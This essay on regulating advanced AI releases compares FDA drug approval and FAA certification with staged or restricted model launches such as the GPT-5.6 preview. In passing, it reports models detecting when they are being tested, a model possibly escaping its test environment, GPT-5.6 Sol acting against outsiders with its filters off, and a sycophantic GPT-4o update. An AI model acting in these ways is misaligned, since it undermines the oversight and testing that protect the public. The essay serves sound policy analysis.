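A law can also divide the burden by making the developer produce the evidence and the government justify any ban once the evidence is complete. Anthropic proposed something close to this in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), four months before its draft leaked. Under the framework, a government agency could act on violations such as a missing risk report or an independent evaluation without enough time or access. The agency could seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the fault. It would have to prove only that the developer's file was deficient, which is far easier than proving an imminent catastrophe.

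The framework offers several ways to limit the agency's power. For example, the agency might have to go to court for every remedy, or a temporary block might lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. A developer could then release a model even if a complete and well-run set of tests was inconclusive.

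After the criticism, Cimino said that the bar for blocking a model can't be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs it. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's provisions on state law and to keep discussing the rest. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate proposal that would let the government block a model and leave the company to challenge the decision in court.

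### What the FDA does with an incomplete application

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for throat infections. The product had passed the company laboratory's tests of flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, recounts how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to reject a drug until 1962, when Congress extended the limit to 180 days and also required evidence that the drug works.

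Today the FDA decides whether a drug application is complete enough for a proper review before it judges the drug's merits. US federal regulations (eCFR) give it 60 days to make the first decision, and it can refuse to file an application that falls short. The FDA's internal procedure describes this refusal as an early signal about omissions, not a final judgement on the drug's scientific merits.

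If the FDA accepts the application, it reviews the evidence and either approves the drug or sends a *complete response letter*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012) requires the letter to describe the specific deficiencies the agency found. The company can then fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing, as IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor to the drug industry, explains.

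This procedure lets the FDA say the evidence is insufficient without calling the drug dangerous. The drug stays off the market, but the company knows what to do next, and outsiders have no reason to treat the letter as proof of harm. An AI regulator could adopt both steps without copying the drug trials.

### Five responses, from a question to a refusal

The mildest response is to ask for more evidence. This makes sense when a particular fact could change the decision and the developer can supply it reasonably soon, such as the chatbot's results without its safeguards. Waiting does little harm while the model is unreleased. If customers are already using the model, as they may be under the EU's rules, the public bears the risk while officials wait for an answer. Requests can also go on indefinitely, because each answer raises another question. The FDA helps prevent this by listing the deficiencies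 in one letter. An AI regulator could also state what result would resolve each deficiency and set a date after which it will decide using the evidence it has.

Refusing to review an incomplete file is appropriate when an official can find the gap without expert judgement, such as a risk with no tests or a report that doesn't identify the model version. Reviewers can then spend their time on files that are ready for review, though the developer loses weeks. But completeness could become another checklist. A developer with no biology tests could add a few multiple-choice questions on virology, and the official would have to accept the file. Expert reviewers would still have to judge whether those questions are any good.

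Limited access means only selected customers may use the model. It suits risks that depend on who uses the model, especially if defenders need a head start. A model that finds software flaws could go first to companies that can repair them. But the public cannot use it, and the chosen companies gain an advantage over their competitors.

Limited access also produces some of the missing evidence. If 20 companies send 300,000 independent requests and careful monitoring finds no harmful reply, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is about one in 100,000 for similar requests. But criminals would use the model differently from trusted companies, so this result is weak evidence about misuse. And if the worry is that the model might act on its own, giving even one customer access may be too risky.

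A regulator can also approve a model for a limited time with monitoring. This suits harms that people notice and can reverse, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Monitoring costs money, and customers may build their business around a model that later becomes unavailable. The bigger problem is that companies may not keep the promises they make to get approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31%. A regulator can reduce this problem by letting the approval lapse unless the promised evidence arrives, but it must be willing to do so even when the product is popular.

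Refusing approval is appropriate when the possible harm is catastrophic and neither limited access nor monitoring would contain it. Refusal deprives people of the model's benefits, and some refused models will have been safe enough to approve. It can also fail to reduce the danger if the developer keeps using the model internally or a foreign competitor releases a similar one. A refusal is less likely to be permanent if the decision makers tell the developer in writing exactly what evidence would change their decision.

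### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group before everyone else. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

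OpenAI launched the preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each participant, and that OpenAI had expected the release to be staggered somewhat, but not restricted so strictly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used milder wording, describing the participants as trusted partners whose participation it had "shared with the government".

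OpenAI said Sol, the most capable version, had not reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not on its own turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI conceded that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. It still objected to making government-controlled access the norm, arguing that this would keep the best tools from users who need them, including network defenders.

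The preview lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the government had given OpenAI the go-ahead after further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the agency was then called. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, citing the executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI evidently felt it could not ignore the request. It had seen the government force Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 earlier that month. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 within days.

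A short preview with extra testing was a reasonable response to uncertainty and less drastic than a ban, but the procedure lacked almost everything that makes the FDA's process fair. OpenAI had no public standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal, and the public received no account of which doubts the extra tests had resolved. Mowshowitz argues that such episodes show the government can already block models, but only in a terrible, improvised way, and that a formal power would be better. Someone who distrusts the government could conclude instead that officials who apply this much pressure without a law shouldn't get a formal power to block models.

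### What waiting costs

Every response except immediate approval costs time, so a regulator should ask whether the extra evidence is worth it. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is too dangerous, $q$ the chance that further testing would reveal this, $H$ the harm that the regulator would then prevent and $C$ the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$p \times q \times H > C$$

If one such model in ten is too dangerous and the extra test would catch half of those, waiting for the test is justified only if the harm from releasing a dangerous model is more than 20 times the harm from the delay. If the test would catch only one in 20 of the dangerous models, the harm from release has to be more than 200 times as large. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but even with rough guesses, the formula shows that a regulator worried about a catastrophe may be right to wait for a good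 test and wrong to hold a model back for another benchmark that a dangerous model would pass.

The benefits people lose during a delay are real but hard to see, because nobody can name the patient whose diagnosis came too late while a model was waiting for approval. The regulator would be publicly blamed for an attack that used an approved model, so a cautious official will tend to wait too long. A company that loses money every day of the delay will tend to push for approval too soon.

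Small developers suffer most from fixed costs. An audit that costs half a million dollars hardly matters to a company that spends billions on computing, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organisations to have fewer resources for rigorous testing and reports. Most proposals therefore exempt small developers. Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such exemptions rest on the assumption that a small company can't build a very dangerous model, which becomes harder to defend as training gets cheaper. Start-ups that build on a large company's model also have to wait for that model to be approved, even if they are exempt themselves.

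A delay may also restrict only the public, because the developer's own staff can keep using an unreleased model to write code or design its successor. The model could still break out of its test environment, or a thief could steal its weights. Outsiders also know less about what the most advanced systems can do than they would after a release. In the formula, internal use makes $H$ smaller, because refusing a public release no longer prevents all the harm. A decision to restrict a model should therefore state whether the developer may use it internally, for which work and under what supervision. Anthropic's framework partly addresses internal use by requiring companies to include in their risk reports any internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones.

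### Whether drug-style approval suits AI

Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to stop a product based on the results. The two powers reinforce each other. Because a company needs approval, it tests more than it otherwise would, and the regulator can set rules for those tests. Drug companies also expect to return with their next product, so they have a reason to keep the regulator's trust. AI developers return every few months, which should strengthen this incentive.

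The arrangement works for drugs under conditions that AI meets only partly:

| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | The approved molecule | Further training or a new scaffold can change what a model does |
| Known companies | Companies identify themselves to get patents and approval | The big developers are well known, but many others may adapt their models |
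| Measurable risks | Researchers know to look for liver damage and can count the cases | Some of the worst harms have never happened, so nobody can say how likely they are |
| Visible tests | Companies register trials, which involve hospitals and outside scientists | Developers do much of their testing in private |
| Visible development | Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug | Computing providers may notice a huge training run, but small or foreign projects could escape attention |

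The most serious mismatch between drug approval and AI approval is that AI's risks can't be measured in the same way. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough housing slump because nobody had imagined one. Drugs are also less dangerous than powerful models before approval, since a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that somebody will steal it and use it for something else. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but AI developers face no similar supervision.

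Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. US drug regulators began in 1906 with only the power to inspect products and remove them after sale, and the system developed over most of a century as testing methods improved. Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from lighter AI rules too, but they acknowledge that learning by experience is a poor plan for harms a society may not recover from.

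Some of their doubts look weaker than they did in 2024. The most capable models still come from a handful of companies, all known to governments. But testing has become harder in at least one respect, because some models now detect when they are being tested, which no drug can do.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and bases its design on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. The regulator gets involved long before the product is finished:

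1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing applies for permission. It describes the model, the training schedule and the abilities it expects at each stage, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release. The developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
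3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a card that sets out how the developer may release it and which safety measures must continue afterwards.

Requiring permission before training addresses theft and internal use of the model, which a decision at release comes too late to prevent. It also lets the regulator compare the model's abilities, as they develop, with the developer's forecast. If the model is much more capable than expected halfway through training, that is a reason to pause and investigate before any final test.

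The list of requirements resembles a fixed-test standard, except that the regulator writes it for one model. That should make it more relevant, but a danger that nobody puts on the list can still go untested. *Certified Safe* names this as one of its five main challenges. The others are the difficulty of designing reliable experiments, companies releasing models or using them internally without permission, a computing threshold that may sort models badly, and the burden on American innovation. The design would work best for dangers that experts already know how to test. For other dangers, it establishes when the regulator should ask for evidence but can't provide a good experiment.

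### When to reopen an approval

An approval covers a particular model under particular conditions, and both will change. US drug law provides for such changes by letting the FDA withdraw an approval, after notice and a chance for a hearing, on the basis of new information. The statute quoted in *Pfizer, Inc. v. Richardson* (1970) requires the agency to evaluate that information together with the earlier evidence. An AI regulator can likewise build on the earlier evidence by asking which part of the original argument has failed and whether the rest is still enough to justify approval.

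The most obvious reason to reopen a decision is that the developer has changed the model. Reviewing every small update would take too long, so there has to be a rule for which changes require a review. Anthropic's framework would require a new safety report when a model is materially more capable in a listed area of danger than any the company has released, or when it has similar ability but materially weaker safeguards. The second condition is important because loosening a filter can raise the risk without making the model more capable. But neither condition would clearly have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A short set of behaviour tests on every update would help catch such changes.

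New tools can make an approval out of date even if the developer changes nothing. If someone publishes a scaffold that raises model B's score on the practice server from 19 to 30, the model's approval is based on a result that understates what users can do with it. The regulator could repeat the most important tests every few months with the best tools available at the time, starting with models that passed narrowly.

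After an incident, the regulator has to work out which claim the incident undermines. In AISI's July 2026 exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions against outsiders while its filters were off. These actions weaken any argument that Sol behaves well without filters, but an argument that filters protect the public may still hold. The regulator could restrict unfiltered access immediately and leave ordinary customers' access unchanged while it investigates.

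A faulty test affects every approval that relied on it. OpenAI could simply stop recommending two faulty coding benchmarks, but a regulator would need to know which models it had approved using a faulty test, so it should record the tests behind each decision. Developers did nothing wrong, so it would be fair to give them time to submit replacement evidence, unless the fault may have hidden a serious danger.

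Reopening an approval is useful only if somebody can still withdraw the product. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the poisonous sulfanilamide, and they retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. A company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off much faster. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator has to treat the decision to approve its release as permanent.
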